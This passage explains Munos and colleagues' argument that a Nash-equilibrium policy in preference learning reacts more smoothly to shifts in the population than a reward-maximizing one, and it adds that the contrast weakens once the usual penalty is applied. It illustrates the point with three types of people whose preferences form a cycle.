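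Munos and colleagues also argue that mixing makes a system less sensitive to small changes in the population. In their example, three types of people each have one firm preference, and the three preferences form a circle. If one type makes up 32.3% of the population instead of a third, the Nash policy gives the three responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. A system that always picks the highest reward gives only one response, and it switches to a different one if another type becomes slightly more common than the rest. However, this contrast holds only without the usual penalty. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the reward-trained system would give the responses about 37%, 30% and 33% of the time, and these shares would also change gradually.
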